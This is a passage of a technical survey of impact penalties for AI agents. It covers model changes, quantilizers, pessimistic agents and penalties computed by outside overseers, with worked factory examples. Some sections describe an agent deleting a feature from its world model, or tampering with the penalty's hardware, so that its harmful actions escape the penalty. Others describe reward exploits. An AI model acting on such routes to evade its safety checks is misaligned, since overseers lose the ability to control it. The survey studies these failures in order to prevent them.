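Lindner and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by considering good side effects. If the AI running a chemical plant found a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost, people would want it to do so, but an impact penalty would discourage it. They note that attainable utility preservation can reflect what people value through the choice of auxiliary goals, but nobody knows how to choose goals that reflect those values well across all states.

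This conclusion weakens the original case for impact penalties, which was that avoiding change is simpler than specifying what people value. The case still has some force, because a penalty may need much less information than a complete objective. Naiff and Goel argue that a penalty can safely overestimate some impacts, though this makes the agent less useful. A penalty can also track features that people don't value in themselves. If the moon vanished, for example, the effects on things people do care about would be enormous. People who disagree about whether an invasion is good will also usually agree that it is a large change.

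Matthew Barnett made a related point in a comment on Turner's 2019 post (published as TurnTrout): an agent that maximises a slightly wrong goal may cause a catastrophe, but a penalty built from slightly wrong auxiliary goals need not. This seems right for small errors in the weights, but it does not cover the orbit example, where the measure is wrong by many orders of magnitude. Whoever sets the weights must at least rank human lives above planetary orbits, and the agent could learn such rankings from people.

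### When the model's terms change

An agent that improves its model may replace the features used to define its penalty. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. Its new model may not include atoms, and the agent can no longer tell which states satisfy its goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

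De Blanc's proposed remedy is a map $f$ from states of the new model to states of the old. An agent whose old utility function is $U$ can then value a new state $x$ at $U(f(x))$. To find $f$, a program adjusts it together with a map in the opposite direction, so that each model can be used in place of the other to predict the results of actions and the agent's observations as accurately as possible.

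In the only test, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions, wants to stand at the right-hand end, and then learns that the corridor has five. In the best of ten runs, the method matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and divided the new middle position about equally between the two old middle positions. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as one would hope. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models.

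Even a successful translation of an impact penalty into a more detailed model can leave out harms to features the old model lacked. Suppose the new model includes a river and the old one does not. The map $f$ may send the state with a clean river and the state with a dirty one to the same old state, which has no river. The translated penalty is then the same for both, even though the new model distinguishes them.

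A penalty could instead use whatever features the current model has. Arbital's entry considers a general measure of distance that would work for atoms, quarks or chess moves, and acknowledges that defining one is far from trivial. Such a penalty would cover the river once the model represented it. But it would also change whenever the model was refined, so a weight tested on the old model might forbid everything or nothing on the new one.

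Naiff and Goel use Armstrong's term "model splintering" for the wider problem, in which a concept that worked in one model breaks down in the next. A plant's first model might have a single variable for waste. If a better model divides waste into 40 substances, the original penalty doesn't settle how much each substance should count. People face similar changes. In Naiff and Goel's example, someone who loses their religious faith may stop regarding private blasphemy as important.

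When their beliefs change, people often decide how to apply an old concept by asking what it was for. Kaj Sotala, in another comment on Turner's post, gives an example from American law, which once gave landowners control of all the airspace above their land. Under that rule, every long flight would have involved many trespasses, so Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Turner found it unclear how to apply such a test when the underlying values also seem undefined. Sotala replied that the deepest values, such as feeling safe or loved, survive most changes of belief. An impact penalty contains no such underlying value unless its designers include one.

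### Features that survive a change of model

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give exact conditions under which a feature is certain to carry over. They consider two models that make the same predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain them with different hidden variables. In each model, the hidden variable $\Lambda$ must account for the whole connection between the observations:

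$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

A hidden variable is a natural latent if it also satisfies a second condition, that either observation alone is enough to work it out:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

A natural latent in one model is provably always a function of the hidden variable in the other. No other kind of hidden variable has this guarantee, because the other model could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as its hidden variable, so any variable with the guarantee must be recoverable from each. Both results hold approximately if the conditions for a natural latent do.

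Temperature is one of their examples. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium can be determined from either of two distant parts, which are otherwise independent. De Blanc's agent should therefore be able to recover its goal from a quantum model that makes the same predictions about the gas.

The theorem also supports the hope that better models will include more of what matters. Suppose that water samples from two places on a river each show whether the river is polluted, and have nothing else in common. Any model that predicts both samples correctly and explains why they agree must represent the pollution in some form. But the theorem doesn't guarantee this for a plant controller that never has to predict a river sample. Natural latents also do not always exist. For example, the second condition fails if a leak shows up in only one of two wells. Even when a translation exists, somebody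 has to find it and give the feature a weight in the penalty.

People's concepts may not correspond to anything real. In Wentworth's earlier example, a person cares whether ghosts are happy, but an AI that tried to preserve the ghosts' actual happiness would have nothing to preserve.

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth considers a different gap between what people care about and what they can see. An AI shows someone pictures of two possible worlds and asks which is better. In one, a genocide is taking place in a distant country. The pictures don't show it, so the person ranks the worlds about equally, although they would much prefer the one without the genocide. An AI that used these rankings to set its penalty weights could model the genocide perfectly and still give it no weight.

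### An agent that can change its own model

Naiff and Goel warn that an agent might alter its model to make its actions look harmless. This concern becomes more pressing as agents gain more control over what they learn. Suppose the factory agent's penalty tracks only water, with $\lambda = 1$. The safe process earns 0.9 and the cheap one earns $1 - 1 = 0$. If the agent deletes water from its model, the cheap process earns 1 with no penalty. An agent that judges the deletion by the penalty it will compute afterwards therefore gains 0.1 by deleting water and switching from the safe process to the cheap one.

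An agent that judges the deletion with its present model will refuse, because it foresees that it would then run the cheap process and foul the water, for a total of 0. Armstrong and Levinstein argue more generally that an AI committed to low impact will make sure its future versions are too, but they did not find this fully reassuring. If the penalty's definition amounts to the output of a particular piece of hardware, the AI can modify the hardware. The AI might also change how it processes information before the penalty calculation begins.

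Naiff and Goel think an agent has a stronger incentive to tamper with its world model than with its reward signal, because changing the model also helps it achieve goals in the real world. Designers can't simply forbid such changes, because the agent learns by making them.

Designers can freeze the part of the model that the penalty uses, as the SafeLife researchers did with the network that defined the auxiliary goal. Naiff and Goel suggest training a separate impact classifier once the agent has a good world model, so that training the classifier doesn't change the world model. Freezing the penalty's model removes the agent's opportunity to tamper with it, but also means the model can't be updated if, for example, a plant's by-product is later found to reach a river.

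## The view that protection must come from outside the agent's model

On a third view, it is a mistake to compute the safeguard from the agent's representation at all, because the penalty's model belongs to the agent whether it is frozen or keeps changing. Some methods instead draw on what people notice. People who live beside a river can smell that something is wrong even if a plant's controller has no variable for water. Other methods keep the agent close to behaviour that people already trust, which can reduce harm to the river before anyone has thought of the river.

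### Learning a penalty from people's reports

In a method that Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein published in 2020, the agent starts with no knowledge of its side effects. According to the survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues, it receives penalties from outside, proportional to the severity of each side effect, and may observe nothing else of the harm. The agent fits a second reward function to these penalties and plans again.

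In this method, the agent first works out the highest task reward it could earn. Instead of a weight $\lambda$, the designer sets a slack, the amount of that reward the agent may give up. The agent then chooses the policy with the smallest learned penalty within that limit.

The factory agent's model omits water. The cheap process earns 1 and fouls the groundwater, while the safe process earns 0.9. After people report the harm a few times, the agent associates a penalty with the cheap process. With a slack of 0.15, it switches to the safe process. With a slack of 0.05, it cannot accept the 0.1 loss, so it continues to foul the groundwater however severe the reports are. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore consider the method unsuitable for safety-critical harms.

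The argument from $\phi$ does not apply to this penalty, which attaches to the action rather than to a forecast of its results. But the agent still has to recognise when the action is harmful. Suppose the cheap process does damage only when the water table is high, which happens one day in ten, and the agent has no variable for the water table. It receives a penalty of 10 on one day and 0 on the other nine, though all ten days look the same to it. If it averages these penalties, it learns a penalty of 1 for every day. It will then avoid the process on the nine harmless days too or, if the slack is too small, use it on the harmful day as well. The survey lists such conflicting reports as an open problem.

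The method cannot prevent the first instance of a harm, because someone has to notice the damage, trace it to the agent and report it. People can realistically do this when the harm is quick and visible. In Boston, self-driving cars programmed not to hit obstacles stopped for gulls that would not move from the road. Engineers later taught the cars to edge forward and startle the birds. Reports about the chemical plant's by-product would come much later, if at all. Saisubramanian and colleagues add that feedback is expensive to collect and may be biased or late.

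People can also change the agent's surroundings instead of its objective. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein later proposed having a person rearrange the environment to reduce side effects, while the agent remains unaware of them. If a robot dirties a rug by pushing boxes over it, somebody could roll up the rug. The agent's model does not need to represent the harm, but the person must know about it and be able to alter the place where it happens. This approach also works badly if the agent's policy changes often, because each change may require a new arrangement.

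### Asking which features may change

Zhang, Durfee and Singh had a robot ask permission before causing a side effect. As Saisubramanian and colleagues describe the 2018 version, the robot's model marks some features as ones that people may or may not want changed. The robot first looks for a plan that does its task without changing any of these features. If it finds one, it goes ahead. Otherwise it asks a person about a few of them, chosen to minimise regret (how much worse its eventual plan could be than the best permitted one), and plans again.

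Suppose a robot can reach a storeroom by one route that dirties a rug or by another that leaves a door open and scrapes a wall. If the person allows the dirty rug, one answer is enough. If the person forbids both the dirty rug and the scraped wall, the robot can use neither route and doesn't need to ask about the door. In 2020 the researchers extended the method to find sets of features that together block every plan if the person forbids changing them. If the person forbids all those changes, the robot stops work.

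The robot never changes a listed feature without permission, assuming that side effects follow from actions with certainty and that the list is complete. This approach is more cautious than learning from reports, because the person answers before any damage occurs.

Because the method relies on the list, it fails for a feature that the agent cannot name. A robot with variables for the rug, the door and the wall can ask a person about eight combinations of changes to them, but none includes the cold store behind the door. The robot also has no uncertainty about the cold store that would prompt it to ask. In its model, a plan that spoils the food by leaving the door open changes only the door, so a person who says the door may stay open unknowingly approves spoiling the food.

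Asking people questions is also harder when the agent's model is learned, because its features may have no names. A person can answer a question about a rug but not one about the 37th number in a latent state. Saisubramanian and colleagues say that finding representations people can understand in such questions is largely an open problem.

The robot could instead ask about the action itself, such as whether it may prop this door open overnight. A person who knows about the cold store would refuse. This is an improvement because the answer draws on everything the person knows, not only on the robot's list. But the robot needs a reason to ask about this action among thousands of others, and a person who has never been behind the door will not refuse.

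### Finding situations that the model merges

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tried to predict where an agent would need that kind of help. A person demonstrated the task in the real setting or corrected the agent's mistakes, which revealed some of the agent's blind spots, such as roads where there might be an ambulance. A classifier trained on these noisy examples estimated how likely other states were to be blind spots, so that the agent could ask for help in the likely ones.

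The classifier can use only features the agent has. It may learn that busy junctions are risky, but it cannot learn that ambulances are the reason. This would still be useful for an impact penalty, since a designer could make the agent stop and ask in regions where its forecasts have proved unreliable.

The rarer the hidden condition, the more reports it takes to find. If an ambulance is on one in every 500 roads that look identical to the agent, the chance that 100 randomly chosen reports all miss the ambulances is $0.998^{100}$, or about 82%. A 95% chance of catching at least one takes about 1,500 reports. The person must also recognise the mistake. Most drivers know to pull over for an ambulance, but a farmer correcting an agent's treatment of sick cattle in 1995 would have approved of the drug that killed the vultures.

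### Sampling from behaviour that people already trust

Another approach limits how unusual the agent's behaviour can be, without trying to identify the harm. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent of this kind called a quantilizer. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, which might weight each action by how likely a person would be to take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility and draws one at random from the top fraction $q$. With that base distribution and $q = 0.1$, it imitates the best-scoring tenth of what people do.

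Let $b(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ under the base distribution and $p_q(a)$ its probability under the quantilizer. Drawing from the top fraction means discarding the rest and scaling up what remains by $1/q$, so no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. For any cost $c(a)$ that is never negative, it follows that

$$\sum_a p_q(a)\, c(a) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{q} \sum_a b(a)\, c(a).$$

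The inequality holds even if nobody knows what $c$ is, because it depends only on how often the agent takes each action. For example, $c$ could be damage to a river that appears in no model. If people's usual behaviour carries a one-in-a-million risk of some disaster, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ carries a risk of at most one in ten thousand.

Suppose a factory's managers have used 1,000 production plans, all equally likely, with profits spread evenly between 0 and 1. The most profitable plan poisons the groundwater. An agent that maximises profit always picks it. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ picks it 1% of the time and earns about 0.95 on average, compared with 0.5 for the managers. With $q = 0.01$, the average profit rises only to about 0.995, but the chance of poisoning the groundwater rises to 10%. The bound holds with equality here because the harmful plan is the most profitable one.

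According to MIRI, no other strategy with the same limit on cost achieves a higher expected utility. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, spells out what this optimality depends on. Split the true value of an action into the reward the designer wrote down, $U$, and everything it leaves out, $I$. If the omitted part is never positive and averages at least $-k$ under the base distribution, then

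$$\mathbb{E}_{p_q}[U + I] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{p_q}[U] - \frac{k}{q}.$$

If the omitted part can also be good, by up to $c$ per action, the guaranteed value falls by a further $(1/q - 1)\,c$. Suppose managers do unrecorded maintenance worth 1 on nine days out of ten, and on the tenth day dump waste that does 9 units of harm. The omitted effects average zero, so the managers appear to do no net harm. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ may select only the dumping, which does 9 units of omitted harm every day. The original inequality still holds, since the managers' dumping does an average of 0.9 units of harm a day and ten times that is 9. A designer therefore has to judge the base distribution by the harm it does, without subtracting hidden benefits. If the omitted part has no upper or lower limit, Carey proves that only exact imitation has a guarantee.

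Carey also tested quantilizers trained on recorded human play in three simulated tasks, each with a flawed reward. One rewarded a car in a valley for being far to the right when it was supposed to reach a finishing line. Another rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward when it was supposed to travel. The third was a pinball game in which a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three, agents that maximised the flawed reward did badly on the true reward, and the quantilizers did better.

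Imitating all the recorded play was a tougher comparison. Only the hopping-robot quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ did substantially better, and in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse. Pinball was the only task for which the theory gave any assurance. The quantilizers learned from a limited sample of human play (380 games for pinball) and could only approximate the distribution in the theorem. The results show that staying close to human behaviour prevents the worst exploits, but they give little evidence that a quantilizer is preferable to a good imitator.

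### Rare actions repeated every day

The bound covers only one decision. Suppose a harm occurs only if the factory flushes its tanks three days in a row, and managers flush them on one day in a hundred, independently of other days. The chance that managers cause the harm in any given three days is one in a million. If flushing is the highest-scoring action, an agent that quantilizes separately each morning with $q = 0.01$ flushes every day and is certain to cause the harm.

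The agent can avoid this by choosing a complete three-day plan from the distribution of such plans, which restores the limit of one in ten thousand. But a three-day plan made entirely of top-1% actions is a one-in-a-million plan, so the agent will hardly ever use it, harmful or not. The agent therefore has to stay closer to ordinary human performance as tasks get longer.

MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions, under an assumption about the independence of costs, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for it.

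The quality of the base distribution is harder to secure. If managers dump waste on 5% of days, the bound for $q = 0.01$ is 500%, which rules out nothing. No one can measure the base risk of a harm that nobody has identified, either. A million past decisions without a disaster suggest a risk below about three in a million, but only for disasters that people would have noticed and traced to the decision. Quantilizers therefore protect best against strange new plans, such as a stock-market scheme that no human trader would try. They offer almost no protection against a harm that people are already causing without knowing it. Treating cattle with diclofenac was common in India by the late 1990s, and a quantilizer trained on farmers' decisions would have recommended it.

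### Assuming the worst about what has never happened

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, prove a guarantee against novel harms for an idealised agent that also learns from its own experience. The agent considers an enormous set of possible world models and updates the probability of each one as it observes more. At every step it takes the most probable models until they cover more than a fraction $\beta$ of its total belief. It then picks the policy with the best worst case among them:

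$$\pi = \arg\max_{\pi'} \; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V^{\pi'}_\nu,$$

where $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the set of models it has taken and $V^{\pi'}_\nu$ is the discounted reward that policy $\pi'$ would earn if model $\nu$ were true. A mentor, such as a person, is available to act on the agent's behalf. The agent defers to the mentor at random, more often when the mentor might do much better, and always when its own worst case is zero.

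The proof rests on a simple device. Let $\mu$ be the true world and $E$ an event that has never happened, such as the release of a certain substance into a river. Now consider a twin model $\mu_E$, which matches $\mu$ exactly until $E$ happens and predicts zero reward for ever afterwards. As long as $E$ has not happened, no observation can favour one over the other, so the twin keeps the same share $c_E$ of the true model's probability. If $\beta$ is high enough to include the twin, the worst case for any action that brings about $E$ is zero, and the agent picks another action or defers. The probability that it never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

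$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the probability the agent initially gives the true world. Designers don't have to describe $E$ or even think of it.

The agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. Suppose $w(\mu)$ is 0.01 and the twin is a millionth as probable as the true model. To keep the risk below 1%, $1-\beta$ must be at most $10^{-10}$, so the agent must plan for the worst among models that cover all but a ten-billionth of its belief. Cohen and Hutter note that a long period in which the mentor chooses every action can make $w(\mu)$ much larger. But even if $w(\mu)$ reached 0.5, $1-\beta$ could be only 50 times larger, and watching the mentor does not raise $c_E$.

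The theorem also assumes that the agent's set of models includes the true world and the twin for every event within a chosen limit of computational complexity, and that actual rewards never fall to zero. The protection therefore comes from a set of models so rich that it contains a disastrous version of nearly every novelty, which is not quite a safeguard outside the agent's model. A factory controller with one hand-written model of its machinery gets no guarantee, because it has no such twins.

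An event in this theorem is a set of interaction histories, each made up of the agent's past actions, observations and rewards, plus the action it is about to take. Running a new chemical process for the first time is such an event, but running it while the water table is high is not if the agent never observes the water table. The agent can still avoid any harm from running it then by never running the process. But if the mentor has already run it on a harmless day, the process has a precedent and the theorem no longer covers it. A mentor who unknowingly causes a harm also sets a precedent and removes the protection, so somebody still has to notice that the mentor's action is harmful.

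### What pessimism costs

The agent's caution about new events applies to good ones too. With high probability, it sees no value in any unprecedented event that the theorem covers, including a cleaner process that nobody has tried. It can act on its own only because $\beta$ is below 1, which excludes the least probable twins. If $\beta$ were 1, there would be a twin predicting a bad outcome for every new step, and the agent would always defer to the mentor.

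Cohen and Hutter nevertheless prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. It does better in their example, where the mentor flips a coin at every step and earns 1 for heads and 0.5 for tails. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time. This is an advantage over imitation, but the example is tiny, and for complex tasks they offer only informal reasons to expect the agent to surpass a human mentor.

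These performance results hold in the limit of infinite time, with no bound on how long the agent takes to approach that performance. The calculation is also intractable unless the set of models is very simple. Cohen and Hutter hope that approximations will preserve the guarantees. But an approximation that keeps only a manageable number of models is likely to drop the improbable twins first, and those are the ones that protect against events nobody has thought of.

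### Penalties computed by other evaluators

An impact penalty can also use somebody else's representation. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the structure of attainable utility preservation but replace its Q-values with scores from outside evaluators, which they call overseers. An overseer can be a smaller language model, a safety rule or anything else that assigns a number to an action. Write $g_i(s,a)$ for the score that overseer $i$ gives to action $a$ in state $s$, and $a_0$ for a cautious default action. The penalty is

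$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| g_i(s,a) - g_i(s,a_0) \right|,$$

and the agent picks the action with the highest $U(s,a) - \lambda_t\, \Delta(s,a)$, where $U$ is its own score for the action. The overseers don't have to agree on what is good. An action costs more the further their scores for it differ from their scores for the default.

The weight $\lambda_t$ changes as the agent works. After each step, somebody or something observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 (no harm) and 1, and the weight becomes

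$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the average loss the designer will tolerate and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustments. With both at 0.1, a harmful step raises the weight $\lambda$ by 0.09 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.01, so $\lambda$ holds steady when one step in ten is harmful. Designers therefore don't have to find a good $\lambda$ by trial and error, as they did with earlier penalties.

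Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss over the first $n$ steps is at most

$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{n},$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the starting weight and $\bar\lambda$ is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the default. If $\bar\lambda$ is 1, $\lambda_0$ is 0 and $\eta$ is 0.1, the extra term is 0.11 after 100 steps and 0.011 after 1,000. The result holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary picks. It requires the default to be harmless and every other action to have a penalty above zero. Lindner and colleagues warn that a harmless default is hard to design for tasks that need continuous control. An expert could write a safe policy to serve as one, but this takes time and is not always possible.

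### Results in MACHIAVELLI and a wildlife gridworld

The researchers tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based adventure games in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the available actions, usually about five, for their value in the game. Five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers, one each for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The default was the action with the fewest ethical violations, and the loss counted violations beyond that minimum. Each figure in the table averages ten runs of 100 steps.

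| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0.0% | 35.0 | 0.0% | 250.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

Violations stayed within about three percentage points of every target. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the 15% target did not reduce reward. The trade-off was clearer in *Pendragon Rising*, where the agent with a 10% target earned 76% of the unpenalised agent's reward. This is good evidence that a penalty from weaker evaluators can steer a stronger model without a hand-tuned $\lambda$. But further calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected the violations using the benchmark's 13 categories, and a harm that the detector missed would have counted in neither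 the loss nor the table.

Overman and Bayati also compared their method, which adjusts the weight $\lambda$, with a fixed $\lambda$ in a gridworld where an agent crosses the habitat of eight species that are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. This time the overseers were true Q-values, one for each species. The adjustable weight earned more reward than the fixed one (70 against 62), with harm on a similar share of steps (about 22.9% against 22.5%).

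In a sample summer run, the agent with the adjustable weight harmed fewer animals, 61 against 88. In winter it harmed more, 55 against 19, but explored almost twice as many cells. Overman and Bayati consider this the right trade-off because each cell held fewer animals. Over the two runs combined, however, the agent with the adjustable weight harmed slightly more animals. The loss recorded only whether a step harmed anything, so the weight controlled how often harm occurred but not how much.

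### Overseers with gaps and losses nobody observes

An agent cannot make its actions look harmless by editing its own model if other evaluators compute the penalty. But each evaluator also has a representation, so the argument from $\phi$ applies there too. If none of the evaluators connects the factory's cheap process with groundwater, they have no water-related reason to score it differently from the safe one.

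Overman and Bayati quantify part of this. A penalty weight of $B/\kappa$ is enough to prevent all harm, where $B$ is the largest advantage any action has over the default in the agent's own scores and $\kappa$ is the smallest penalty on any harmful action. If $B$ is 1 and the overseers give every harmful action a penalty of at least 0.5, a weight of 2 is enough. If they barely react to one kind of harm and $\kappa$ is 0.01, the required weight may be 100, which would also block many harmless actions that the overseers find unusual.

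Adding overseers helps if they miss different things. Five copies of one language model with different instructions would probably miss mostly the same things, whereas a hydrologist, a doctor and a sensor in the river would not.

In principle the adjustable weight can make up for weak overseers, because observed losses keep raising $\lambda$ until the agent changes its behaviour. But the update treats a step with unobserved harm as harmless, so $\lambda$ falls by $\eta\alpha$, or 0.01 a step in the example above. A controller that poisons a river unnoticed therefore becomes less cautious every day. If nothing stops $\lambda$ at zero, it eventually turns negative, and the agent then receives a bonus for actions that the overseers score differently from the default. Overman and Bayati prevented this in another experiment by keeping the weight from falling below zero, but the basic algorithm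 has no such floor.

Partial observation biases the result in the same direction. If observers miss half of all harmful steps at random, $\lambda$ settles where the observed rate equals the target, and the true rate is twice the target. Overman and Bayati prove that errors that average to zero matter less over time, but consistent under-reporting does not average out. They also acknowledge that the method controls a long-run rate and is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

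When losses arrive late, the bound grows by the delay in steps divided by $n$. If a plant makes one decision a day and its contamination takes ten years to reach a well, the delay is 3,650 steps. With a target of 10% and the other values as before, the bound on the rate of harmful days takes about 100 years of operation to fall to 20%.
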